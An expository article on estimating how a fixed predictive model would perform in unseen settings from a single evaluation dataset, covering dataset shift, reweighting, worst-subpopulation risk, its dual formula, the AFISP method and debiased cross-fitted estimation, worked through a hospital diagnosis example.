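# Estimating how a fixed model would perform in unseen settings from a single evaluation dataset

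## One evaluation dataset and many possible settings

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that uses the recorded facts about a new case to predict something unknown about it, such as whether a patient has a disease or a borrower will repay a loan. Its developers usually test it on an evaluation dataset, which is a set of labelled cases they kept out of training. These cases tend to come from one hospital, region or period, but the finished model is then used in others. Each such place, period or population is a setting. Settings differ in the people they include and in what staff record about them, and a model that does well in one can do much worse in another.

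Researchers in statistics, machine learning and operations research have looked for ways to estimate how badly a model could do in settings from which they have no data. In the main family of methods, the analyst keeps the model fixed and uses a single evaluation dataset. The analyst specifies which differences between settings to allow for, then computes the model's highest average error under any of them.

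### An average over one mix of patients

Suppose a hospital evaluates a diagnostic model on 1,000 of its patients, who fall into four groups by age and by whether a doctor ordered a particular blood test.

| Group | Patients | Share | Error rate | Wrong diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, untested | 480 | 48% | 5% | 24 |
| Young, tested | 120 | 12% | 15% | 18 |
| Old, untested | 200 | 20% | 10% | 20 |
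| Old, tested | 200 | 20% | 30% | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 100% | 12.2% | 122 |

The loss is the penalty for one prediction, here 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The risk is the average loss over a distribution of cases. Write P for the distribution from which this hospital's patients come, X for the recorded facts about a patient, Y for the true diagnosis, M(X) for the model's diagnosis and ℓ for the loss. Then the risk is

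R(P) = E_P[ℓ(Y, M(X))],

where E_P means the average over P. The 12.2% in the bottom row is the hospital's estimate of it.

The same model could be used at two other hospitals. The first has older patients (60% are old instead of 40%), but its doctors order the blood test at the original rates, for 20% of the young and 50% of the old. The second has the original mix of ages, but its doctors order the test for 40% of the young and 80% of the old.

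| Group | Evaluation hospital | Older hospital | Hospital that tests more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, untested | 48% | 32% | 36% |
| Young, tested | 12% | 8% | 24% |
| Old, untested | 20% | 30% | 8% |
| Old, tested | 20% | 30% | 32% |
| Average error | 12.2% | 14.8% | 15.8% |

The error rate within each group is the same in all three columns. Only the mix of groups changes, which raises the risk by about a fifth in one hospital and by nearly a third in the other.

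If the four error rates had been equal, changing the mix would have made no difference. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) found this pattern in *The Flaw of Averages* when they removed some of the questions of overrepresented kinds from 19 benchmarks, the question sets that developers use to score language models. Scores changed substantially on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions on which models performed unevenly, but changed little on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which performance was more even.

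### What the standard tests estimate

The hospital would normally report a margin of error with its 12.2%. With 1,000 patients, a 95% interval runs from about 10.2% to 14.2%, and the figures for both other hospitals lie above it. A bigger sample from the same hospital would not help. With 100,000 patients, the interval would shrink to within 0.2 points of the estimate, but the estimate would still be wrong for the other two hospitals. The interval accounts only for chance in which patients were sampled from P, not for how another hospital's patient distribution differs from P.

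Cross-validation and the bootstrap share this limit because both reuse a single sample. Cross-validation splits the data at random into several parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been tested on. The bootstrap repeatedly draws cases from the dataset, with replacement, to measure how much the result varies. Every random part has the same mix of cases as the whole, apart from chance differences. For ordinary linear regression, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that the cross-validation estimate tracks the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population better than it tracks the error of the model being evaluated. They also simulated a small, difficult problem, with 90 cases and 1,000 features, in which the usual 90% intervals failed to contain the true error 31% of the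 time. So these tools can go wrong even for the population the data came from.

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested how well cross-validation on one source predicts performance on others, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained and cross-validated four kinds of classifier on each source in turn, then applied them to the other sources. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with a given diagnosis above a random patient without it. Cross-validation was too optimistic on average in 39 of 40 comparisons, by as much as 0.24 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Pooling several sources and splitting them at random did not fix this. Leaving out a whole source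 at a time brought the average bias close to zero, but that requires data from several sources.

The prompts users type into language models also drift. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted real prompts from 2023 and 2024 by month, type of user and location. They fine-tuned open models of that period on one slice and tested them on another. In head-to-head comparisons judged by a stronger model, these models lost an average of 73% of the time to the same models fine-tuned on data from the target slice. This loss rate shows that data from the right slice helped, but it doesn't measure how much worse the losing answers were.

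An average from one setting is also a poor basis for choosing between models. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) took the position of an analyst in 2015 and trained two standard classifiers to predict who uses health care. The two were almost equally accurate on fresh data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years.

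### The cost of more datasets

The obvious remedy is external validation, which means testing the fixed model on labelled data from another setting. It has strong advocates, but it takes a lot of work, even when the data are already public, as the heart recordings were. One source used a different labelling standard from the rest, so Leinonen and colleagues built a translation table with two cardiologists, dropped 2,496 recordings that had no usable label, and imputed one label that the other standard lacked.

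Some datasets cannot be collected, however large the budget. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) gives the example of a loan model. A lender cannot ethically force customers to change their spending habits to test how the model performs. The paper adds that extra datasets support only limited conclusions unless someone can characterise how they differ. If a second hospital has older patients, busier laboratories and different equipment, we cannot tell from a drop in accuracy there which of these caused it, or how the model will perform in a third hospital.

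*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by whether the analyst has labelled cases, unlabelled cases or no cases from the new setting. Worst-case evaluation from one dataset belongs in the last group.

### Kinds of shift

Let Q be the distribution of cases in a new setting. Dataset shift is any difference between Q and P. A distribution over inputs and outcomes splits into the distribution of inputs, P(X), and the distribution of outcomes given inputs, P(Y|X), and either or both can change.

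A shift in P(X) is a covariate shift. Different patients arrive, but patients with the same record have the same chance of disease as before. A shift in P(Y|X) is a concept shift, which could happen if another hospital's laboratory used a different blood assay, so that the same reading went with a different chance of disease. The model's error rate among old, tested patients might then be 45% instead of 30%, and changing the mix of the four groups would not reveal it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of concept shift in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. Images are less affected because people label them consistently. Under label shift, a third standard assumption, the prevalence of the disease changes but its signs stay the same. Covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because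 they are easy to compute with, but *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that neither alone covers common tasks.

An analyst may want something narrower than a change in all the inputs. Let S be the shifting variables and F the fixed ones, and split the distribution as

P(F) × P(S|F) × P(everything else | S, F).

A shift in one conditional distribution replaces P(S|F) and leaves the other two factors unchanged. Subbaswamy and colleagues build their framework on shifts of this form. For the hospital that tests more, F is age and S is whether the doctor ordered the test. For the hospital with older patients, S is age and F is empty. Covariate shift is the special case in which S is all of X and F is empty.

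The 15.8% estimate for the hospital that tests more assumes that the 15% and 30% error rates would still hold there. Doctors usually order a test because something about the patient worries them. If the extra tests go to less worrying patients, the newly tested patients will differ from those tested before, and the error rates will change. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore allow the estimate to be read as "what would happen if doctors changed their policy" only when F contains enough information to account for doctors' reasons for testing, which age alone would rarely do.

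### Reweighting, and where it stops

The calculation behind the table of three hospitals has a general form. The density ratio, w, is how many times more likely a case is under Q than under P. For the hospital that tests more, w is 36/48 = 0.75 for the young and untested, 2 for the young and tested, 0.4 for the old and untested, and 1.6 for the old and tested. Counting each wrong diagnosis w times gives 18 + 36 + 8 + 96 = 158 per 1,000, which is the 15.8% in the table. In symbols,

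R(Q) = E_P[w × ℓ(Y, M(X))].

The right-hand side is an average over P, so an analyst can estimate it from the evaluation dataset without any cases from the new hospital. All single-dataset reweighting methods rely on this identity.

Reweighting fails when the new setting includes cases outside the support of P, which is roughly the kinds of case that can occur under P. If the evaluation hospital admits no children, no reweighting of its 1,000 patients can make them represent a children's ward. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department data, which cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department. Chen and Xia (2026) make the point formally in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The chance of an outcome given an input is defined only for inputs that occur under P,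 so its average over a distribution that includes other inputs can take any value. They restore a well-defined comparison by pairing cases in one setting with nearby cases in the other, but this requires labelled data from both.

### The uncertainty set and the worst case

With one known Q, reweighting would settle the matter. The analyst does not know Q, and so states an uncertainty set U, a collection of distributions that the new setting might have. The worst-case risk is the highest risk that the fixed model has under any of them:

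worst-case risk = the maximum of R(Q) over all Q in U.

If U contains just the three hospitals in the table, the worst-case risk is 15.8%. If U contains every hospital with the original age mix and any policy on ordering the test, the worst case is the hospital that tests everyone, with a risk of 21%. If U contains every possible mix of the four groups, the worst case is a hospital where all patients are old and tested, with a risk of 30%. The model and the data are the same in all three cases, so the differences are due entirely to the choice of U.

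A worst-case risk is an upper bound rather than a forecast. The risk in a setting inside U is usually lower and never higher, but the bound guarantees nothing for settings outside U. The analyst must also estimate the worst-case risk from a finite sample, which introduces error.

### From stock control to model evaluation

The idea is older than machine learning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much a newsvendor should stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In 1973 Soyster proposed choosing decisions against the worst values that uncertain quantities could take within a set, with no probabilities involved. That can be very cautious. Distributionally robust optimization, the field that grew from Scarf's problem, puts the probabilities back and looks for the decision x whose average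 loss is smallest under the worst distribution:

minimise over x the maximum, over Q in U, of E_Q[ℓ(x)].

Early uncertainty sets contained every distribution with a given mean and variance, including many implausible ones. Around 2013, researchers turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data.

The formula has two layers, and the inner one is useful by itself. A bank that already holds a portfolio has no x left to choose, but it may still want to know how much it could lose if its model of the market is wrong. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, defined this risk as the maximum expected loss over all distributions within a set distance of the bank's best guess. Glasserman and Xu (2014) likewise computed the worst error in a risk measurement over models near a baseline. Both used relative entropy, which measures distance by the average logarithm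 of the density ratio and is infinite whenever the alternative allows a case that the baseline rules out. To avoid that restriction in insurance and queueing problems, Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, measured distance by how much probability must move between outcomes and how far, which allows new outcomes. In finance the payoff of a new outcome is often a known formula, but for a diagnostic model, somebody would have to assume the right diagnosis for a patient unlike any on record.

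Machine learning researchers worked on the outer layer before the inner one. Robust training, which chooses the model itself to have a low worst-case risk, has had a mixed record. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tried several such methods on patient subpopulations, and none consistently improved on ordinary training. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that no method for training models to withstand shift had yet consistently brought large gains. Robust training can also require a lot of computation. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) point to an earlier training procedure that solves a problem with n² variables at every step, where n is the number of cases, which means a million variables for 1,000 patients.

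Robust evaluation keeps the model fixed and computes only the maximum. Li and colleagues present this as a deliberately narrower aim. It works however the model was trained, and an outside reviewer such as a drug regulator can do it without retraining anything. Their work draws on finance, since they compute the average loss in the worst subpopulation of a given size, which has the same form as conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure of a portfolio's bad outcomes. Blanchet also came to the problem from operations research. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest disturbance of the data that raises a learned model's risk by a stated amount. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds a fixed language model's performance over a set of plausible target distributions,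 and the set's size depends on how much unobserved variables could matter.

### What divides the field

Much of the disagreement is about what belongs in U. If U is too broad, it includes absurd settings. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example where, under the worst unconstrained shift, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. Some researchers would rule out such settings by holding chosen variables fixed, others by limiting how much the odds of any event can change.

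Once the kind of shift is agreed, someone still has to decide how large a shift to allow. Breuer and Csiszár concede that the size of their set "has to be chosen by hand". Namkoong and colleagues would instead set the highest acceptable loss and then find the smallest shift that reaches it. In the example, a hospital that could accept a 15% error rate would ask how much testing would have to increase for errors to reach that rate.

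A maximum may also not be the right thing to compute, because it treats the next hospital as if an opponent had picked it. Hospitals aren't usually chosen that way, so one can instead treat the differences between them as random and estimate the expected error and its spread.

The most basic dispute is whether one dataset can be enough under any of these schemes. If the relation between records and disease changes from place to place for reasons that nobody recorded, the first hospital's data may hold little information about the second. Those who give this possibility the most weight conclude that labelled cases from the new setting are necessary.

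## The case for testing the worst subpopulation

One way to choose the uncertainty set is to build it from subpopulations of the evaluation dataset. The hospital's 1,000 patients include many subpopulations, and the model performs much worse on some of them than it does on average. If it performs acceptably on every subpopulation above a certain size, it should also perform acceptably in any setting whose patients resemble one of them.

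Subbaswamy et al. and Li et al. both proposed this test in 2021, drawing on an idea from robust training. The procedure in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* fits a model to limit its loss on every subpopulation of a given size. To test an existing model, the analyst names the shifting variables S and the fixed variables F, picks a share a of the population, and reports the model's loss on the worst subpopulation of that size.

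The main advantage of testing the worst subpopulation is that evaluators don't have to list the vulnerable groups in advance. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varies far more across combinations of age and race than across either alone, so a review that checked age and race separately would miss the worst-served patients. A test over all subpopulations covers such combinations automatically. Li and colleagues also use the philosopher John Rawls's moral argument for judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst-off group.

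### The definition

Let μ(S, F) be the conditional expected loss, which is the model's average loss among cases with the same values of S and F. If S is whether the doctor ordered the blood test and F is age, then the four values of μ are the error rates of the four groups in the first table.

A subpopulation is a rule h(S, F) for choosing cases. For each combination of S and F, h is the fraction of cases to include, from 0 to 1. Subbaswamy and colleagues define the worst-case risk as

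R_a = the maximum over h of (1/a) × E_P[h(S, F) × μ(S, F)],

subject to E_P[h(S, F) | F] = a for every value of F.

Dividing by a turns a total over the chosen cases into an average. Under the constraint, the rule must keep the same fraction of cases at every value of F. At a = 40%, it must keep 240 of the 600 young patients and 160 of the 400 old ones, so the subpopulation has the hospital's original age mix. If F is empty, the constraint requires only that the subpopulation make up 40% of the whole.

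The rule depends only on S and F. It can include more old, tested patients, but it can't select among them by whether the model misdiagnosed them, so right and wrong diagnoses are included at the group's usual rate. The definition thus keeps the distribution of everything else, given S and F, unchanged.

### Three answers for one model

Suppose the hospital sets a = 40%, so it is looking for the worst 400 of its 1,000 patients. Which 400 those are depends on what may shift.

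If anything may shift, S includes the true diagnosis as well as the patient's record, so the rule can select patients by whether the model misdiagnosed them. It selects all 122 misdiagnosed patients and fills the other 278 places with correctly diagnosed patients, which gives a risk of 122/400 = 30.5%.

If only age and testing may shift, the rule selects patients from the four groups, starting with the group with the highest error rate, then the next highest, until it has 400 patients. If age is fixed and only testing given age may shift, it does the same separately among the young and the old.

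| Group | Error rate | All patients | Chosen if age and testing may shift | Chosen if only testing given age may shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, untested | 5% | 480 | 0 | 120 |
| Young, tested | 15% | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Old, untested | 10% | 200 | 80 | 0 |
| Old, tested | 30% | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong diagnoses | | 122 | 86 | 72 |
| Risk | | 12.2% | 21.5% | 18.0% |

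The worst case drops from 30.5% to 21.5% when patients can no longer be selected by whether they were misdiagnosed. The 30.5% figure allows for concept shift, where patients with the same record could be misdiagnosed more often than before. The 21.5% figure applies when every group keeps its original error rate and only the mix of groups changes.

The further drop to 18.0% comes from fixing age. In the 21.5% subpopulation, 70% of patients are old, up from 40%, so part of the 21.5% reflects an older population. With age fixed, all of the increase over 12.2% comes from testing, which rises from 32% of patients to 70%, made up of half of the young and all of the old.

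Subbaswamy and colleagues saw the same effect of fixing variables with a real diagnostic model. At a subpopulation share of 60%, when all of the features could shift, the worst subpopulation had a very different age distribution from the original. When only test ordering could shift, the age distribution stayed the same. Someone interested in test ordering would have learned mostly about age from the broader analysis.

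The broadest version has another drawback when the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The worst-case risk is then the average error rate divided by a, capped at 100%, so two models with the same average error rate always get the same worst-case risk, however unevenly each model's errors are spread across different patients.

### A cap on the density ratio

Choosing a subpopulation of share a also means choosing a density ratio. If the rule includes a fraction h of some kind of case, that kind becomes w = h/a times as common in the subpopulation as in the evaluation data. Since h is at most 1, w is at most 1/a. Conversely, any set of ratios that are at most 1/a and preserve the distribution of F corresponds to a valid rule. The worst subpopulation of share a therefore has the same risk as the worst distribution that preserves the distribution of F and makes no combination of S and F more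 than 1/a times as common.

At a = 40%, the cap is 2.5. The hospital that tests more, from the previous section, has ratios between 0.4 and 2 and the original age mix, so it is in the narrowest set, and its risk of 15.8% is necessarily below that set's bound of 18.0%. The hospital with older patients is outside that set because its age mix differs, but it is in the set that also allows age to shift, and its risk of 14.8% is below the bound of 21.5% for that set.

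When F is empty, Li and colleagues describe the same set in terms of mixtures. A distribution Q belongs to it if the evaluation population can be split into two parts, one of which has distribution Q and makes up at least a fraction a of the whole. A new hospital qualifies if the analyst could have selected such a part with the same mix of patients, even if the new hospital is not literally part of the old one.

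The cap prevents a group from growing beyond 1/a times its original share, but it allows a group to disappear altogether, as untested old patients do in the 18.0% case. Critics who find such disappearances implausible prefer to bound changes in odds. The cap also limits what the test can reveal about rare groups. At a = 40%, a group that makes up 1% of the evaluation data can grow to at most 2.5%, so the bound does not cover a specialist clinic where most patients belong to that group.

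### The dual formula

The definition asks for a search over every possible rule h, and with continuous variables there are infinitely many of them. An equivalent formula, the dual, replaces this with a search for a threshold:

R_a = the minimum over η of E_P[η(F) + (1/a) × (μ(S, F) − η(F))₊].

Here (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η(F) is one threshold for each value of F.

To see why this works, take any permitted rule h and any thresholds η. Because h keeps a fraction a of the cases at each value of F, the average of h × η(F) is a times the average of η(F). The risk under h is therefore

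(1/a) × E_P[h × μ] = E_P[η(F)] + (1/a) × E_P[h × (μ − η(F))].

The last term is largest when h is 1 wherever μ exceeds the threshold and 0 wherever μ falls below it. The term then equals the average of (μ − η(F))₊, divided by a. So for any thresholds, the dual expression is at least as high as the risk under any permitted rule. With the best thresholds, it equals the highest such risk, because the original problem is a linear program and its maximum equals the dual's minimum.

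With age fixed, the best thresholds in the example are 5% for the young and 30% for the old. A fifth of young patients exceed their threshold by 10 percentage points, so the formula gives 5% + 2.5 × 20% × 10% = 10%. No old patients exceed theirs, so the formula gives 30%. Weighting these by the age mix gives 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18.0%, as before.

If F is empty, η is a single number. The best η is the level of μ that separates the worst a-fraction of the population from the rest, and R_a is the average of μ over that worst fraction. This is conditional value-at-risk, applied to μ instead of to money. In the example, η is 10%, so R_a is 10% + 2.5 × (12% × 5% + 20% × 20%) = 21.5%.

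A bank can observe a portfolio's losses directly, but the analyst has to estimate μ because each patient provides only one diagnosis, which is either right or wrong. This makes confidence intervals harder to construct than in finance.

### Choosing what may shift

The analyst should choose S and F based on the change that worries them, as with the two other hospitals in the previous section. Either set can include the outcome. For example, when analyzing a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, Subbaswamy and colleagues fix disease status along with demographics, so sepsis is equally common in every subpopulation they consider.

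S can also include facts the model never uses. A reviewer might worry about a patient's home region even if the model has no access to it. Li and colleagues also allow S to contain a numerical representation of a written description of the case.

If a variable is in neither S nor F, the method assumes that its distribution, given S and F, will be the same in the new setting. For example, an analyst who omits the type of laboratory equipment assumes that it won't matter once S and F are known. Adding a variable to S relaxes that assumption and can only raise the worst-case risk or leave it unchanged, because the worst subpopulation can then be selected using more information. Moving a variable from S to F can only lower the risk or leave it unchanged. A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the variables in S and F.

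### When a shift is a change of policy

Like the earlier 15.8%, the 18.0% is not a reliable forecast of the risk under a new testing policy, because F contains only age. Suppose that unclear symptoms make both a test order and a wrong diagnosis more likely, while the test itself has no effect on the model's errors. If the hospital began testing 70% of its patients, the patients and the wrong diagnoses would be the same, so the risk would stay at 12.2%.

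Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the policy reading is correct under certain conditions. They assume a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. A new policy replaces the function that determines S and leaves the others unchanged. The proof requires no unmeasured confounding, meaning that no unrecorded variable influences two or more recorded ones. It also assumes that S is a single variable and that F contains every variable S does not affect. Any shift in P(S|F) is then equivalent to a change in how S is decided.

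F can safely include more than the reasons for the decision. Once the direct causes of a test order are known, other facts that precede it don't further help predict whether the doctor will order the test. But F must not include consequences of the order, such as the test result. A new policy would change how many patients have results, so an analysis that held the results fixed would rule out the change it was meant to study.

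In the example, unclear symptoms are an unmeasured confounder. If the hospital recorded them and added them to F, tested and untested patients with the same age and symptoms would have the same error rate. Shifting the test orders would then make no difference, and the estimate would return to 12.2%.

By this standard, the sepsis analysis is hard to interpret as a forecast of performance under a new policy. It holds demographics and disease status fixed but not vital signs, which doctors can also consider when they order tests. Its results are better interpreted as describing hospitals with different testing patterns, provided that the patients tested there resemble those tested in the data.

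### Choosing the share

A smaller share allows a larger shift. The table shows how the worst-case risk in the example grows as a falls.

| Share a | Cap on density ratio | Anything may shift | Age and testing may shift | Only testing given age may shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 12.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 15.3% | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| 60% | 1.67 | 20.3% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
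| 40% | 2.5 | 30.5% | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 5 | 61.0% | 30.0% | 21.0% |

The last two columns stop rising at 20% because the worst subpopulation then consists entirely of tested patients or of old, tested patients. When anything is allowed to shift, the risk keeps rising until it reaches 100% at a share of 12.2%.

Li and colleagues suggest choosing the share a based on the smallest group the analyst wants to protect. In the warfarin data, they divide patients aged 50 or over by race and use the share of the smallest group, which is 5%. The resulting bound covers every other group of at least that size that can be defined using S. They add that the choice should depend on the size of the dataset too, because a small share leaves few cases to estimate the worst loss from.

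An analyst who has no natural group in mind can start from the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest share of the population at which the worst-case risk stays within that limit. If the hospital can tolerate a 20% error rate, that share is 46% when both age and testing may shift, and 24% when only testing given age may shift.

An analyst can also avoid committing to a single share. Li and colleagues average the worst-case risk over a range of shares, giving more weight to the shares that matter most to the analyst, and then take the highest average over a chosen family of weightings. They show that the resulting measures are equivalent to coherent risk measures, which finance researchers define by four axioms about how a cautious person should value losses. The worst-case risk for a single fixed share is the simplest of these measures.

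### Using the result

Testing the worst subpopulation helps compare models that perform similarly on average. Li and colleagues tested four standard methods for predicting warfarin doses on data from 4,788 patients, with every feature in S. Earlier research had found that linear regression was at least as accurate on average as more complicated methods. Li and colleagues found that it also performed about as well as the others on the worst subpopulations, even at a share of 5%, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler model. However, all four methods did badly on these subpopulations, with losses up to six times their average.

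Subbaswamy and colleagues compared two sepsis models of the same type, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to be stable when test ordering changes. Using data from 10,000 emergency patients, they tested each model on its own worst subpopulation, so the two results may involve different patients. The stable model's advantage grew as the subpopulation's share of the patients fell, and became statistically significant at shares of 10% or less.

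A reviewer may care more about whether a model improves on existing practice. To check this, Subbaswamy and colleagues found the sepsis model's worst subpopulations and applied qSOFA, a simple bedside warning score, to the same patients. The model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every subpopulation size, and they concluded it was safe relative to the standard of care under many testing patterns.

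That conclusion is too strong. The subpopulation where the model makes the most errors may not be the one where its lead over qSOFA is smallest. A reviewer could look for the subpopulation with the smallest lead by using the difference between the model's loss and qSOFA's as ℓ. Accuracy is also a weak measure for a disease that affects only 2.1% of patients. A rule that never diagnosed sepsis would be about 98% accurate in each of these subpopulations, because the analysis keeps the disease rate fixed.

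Developers can also use the worst subpopulation to write a warning label. In the sepsis analysis, smaller, worse-performing subpopulations had a weaker correlation between having sepsis and having the test. The natural warning is that the model will do worse in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. Doubling the testing rate, however, reduced accuracy only slightly. Such findings would fit existing regulatory practice. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), companies mostly use subgroup results in their submissions to label the device.

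### From a list of patients to a description

A label has to describe patients in words, but the calculation yields only a list of cases. An analyst can see what the cases have in common when there are one or two variables, but this is much harder with dozens. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method called AFISP.

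AFISP begins with the worst-subpopulation calculation, without any fixed variables. It estimates each patient's expected loss from the features in S, ranks the patients, and repeats the calculation for a series of shares. Ties are common when the features are discrete. In the running example, all 200 old, untested patients have the same expected loss, but only 80 of them fit in the worst 400. The public AFISP software can break such ties by adding a little random noise to the estimates.

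The user then sets a minimum acceptable performance and takes the largest subset on which the model performs below it. A second algorithm, SIRUS, learns short rules, such as "has sepsis and anaemia", that distinguish patients in this subset from everyone else. It builds many decision trees and keeps the conditions that recur across them, so the rules depend less on chance patterns in the sample. AFISP discards any rule if the model's performance on the patients it describes is not significantly below the minimum.

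The team tested AFISP on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using data from 60,998 stays at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. They built the model themselves and patterned it on one already in use elsewhere. S contained 91 features, including more than 80 medical conditions. The model had an AUC of 0.986 on all patients and 0.919 on the worst 5%. They set the minimum AUC at 0.944, the score of a baseline model, and the model fell below it on the worst 10% of patients.

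From that 10%, AFISP extracted 13 subgroups. The model did worst on patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, with an AUC of 0.81. Nine of the 13 descriptions combined two features, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them. The largest subgroup made up about 5% of patients, and all of them were hard to detect from the overall average.

An exhaustive search is more thorough but harder to use. Slice Finder, an existing program, checked all 34,716 descriptions with up to two features and flagged 748, including the 13 from AFISP. Many of the 748 covered nearly the same patients. In simulations with one planted problem group, Slice Finder found it about 95% of the time and AFISP about 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Slice Finder's running time grew much faster with the number of features than AFISP's did. AFISP is therefore better suited to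 suggesting which groups to examine than to showing that there are no other problem groups.

Using AUC complicates these results. AFISP selects patients by their expected loss, but AUC measures how well a model ranks patients against one another, so the selected subset may not be the one with the lowest AUC. A group's AUC also depends on how much its patients differ. If nearly everyone in a group is seriously ill, ranking them is hard even for a good model. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (2026), a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery had a much higher AUC for Black patients than for White patients, but the gap shrank once the researchers matched the two groups on their characteristics.

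The AFISP team had evidence that the poor performance on patients with anaemia and lung disease was partly due to the model itself. They had trained it on data from just one of the five hospitals. When they added patients of this kind from the other four and retrained it, its AUC rose for both the subgroup and all patients.

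## Estimating worst-subpopulation loss from a finite sample

The worst-case figures for the example hospital, such as 21.5% when age and testing may shift, assume the analyst knows μ, the average loss for each kind of patient. Counting the errors in each group gives a fair estimate of μ when there are four large groups, but it no longer works with a dozen variables, some of them continuous, because nearly every patient then has a unique record.

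Using the observed losses in place of μ would give 30.5%, the same figure as when anything may shift. The analyst must instead estimate μ with a second model, fitted to predict the diagnostic model's loss from S and F.

### Why the plug-in estimate is biased

The simplest approach is to put the fitted values into the dual formula as if they were the true μ. This gives the plug-in estimate, and any error in the fit carries over to it.

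Flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks usually pull their predictions towards the overall average to avoid fitting noise. Suppose the fit moves each group's estimated error rate halfway towards the hospital's average of 12.2%. The table shows the 400 patients with the highest estimated error rates under this fit.

| Group | True error rate | Fitted error rate | Patients selected | Wrong diagnoses, fitted | Wrong diagnoses, observed |
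| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old, tested | 30% | 21.1% | 200 | 42.2 | 60 |
| Young, tested | 15% | 13.6% | 120 | 16.3 | 18 |
| Old, untested | 10% | 11.1% | 80 | 8.9 | 8 |
| Total | | | 400 | 67.4 | 86 |
| Risk | | | | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The fit ranks the groups correctly, so it selects the right patients, but the plug-in estimate is still almost five points too low. A fit that follows chance patterns can make the estimate too high. It overstates the loss for some kinds of patient, and the calculation tends to select those patients because it uses the highest fitted values.

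More data reduces these errors, but often slowly, so the plug-in estimate can be off by more than its margin of error even in a large sample.

Comparing fitted and observed losses among the selected patients corrects the estimate. The fit predicts 67.4 wrong diagnoses, but the model made 86. Dividing the difference of 18.6 by 400 patients gives 4.65 percentage points, and adding these raises the estimate to 21.5%. An estimator corrected this way is called debiased, because small errors in the fitted μ then have only a second-order effect on the result.

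Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, developed such a correction for a related problem, estimating a treatment's average effect on the subpopulation it serves worst. Subbaswamy and colleagues adapted it to model evaluation in 2021. Li and colleagues used a plug-in estimate in their 2021 conference paper and added a correction later. They still use the plug-in estimate to find the smallest share at which the worst-case risk is acceptable, so their estimate of that share can be biased.

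### The procedure step by step

The version by Subbaswamy and colleagues works as follows.

1. Split the evaluation dataset at random into several folds. They used ten in their sepsis analysis.
2. Set one fold aside. On the remaining folds, fit a model that predicts each patient's loss from S and F. The diagnostic model itself stays fixed.
3. On those same folds, find the threshold, which is the level that a fraction a of the fitted values exceed. If there are fixed variables, find a threshold for each value of F with quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile instead of an average.
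4. In the fold set aside, select the patients whose fitted loss is above the threshold.
5. Compute the dual formula on that fold from the fitted values, and add the correction from the observed losses.
6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the results.

Write μ̂ for a patient's fitted loss, η̂ for the estimated threshold, and ĥ for 1 if the patient is selected and 0 otherwise. Each patient then has the score

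η̂ + (1/a) × (μ̂ − η̂)₊ + (1/a) × ĥ × (ℓ − μ̂),

and the estimate of the worst-case risk is the average score. The 95% interval is this average plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the square root of the number of patients.

Fitting μ on one part of the data and applying it to another is called cross-fitting. Without it, a flexible model could memorise which patients were misdiagnosed and then select them, pushing the estimate towards 30.5%. The threshold depends only on fitted values, not on outcomes. Jeong and Namkoong note that an analyst can therefore estimate it more precisely using unlabelled records, which are often cheap.

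The score has a simpler form. For a selected patient, (μ̂ − η̂)₊ is just μ̂ − η̂, so the two μ̂ terms cancel and leave

η̂ + (1/a) × ĥ × (ℓ − η̂).

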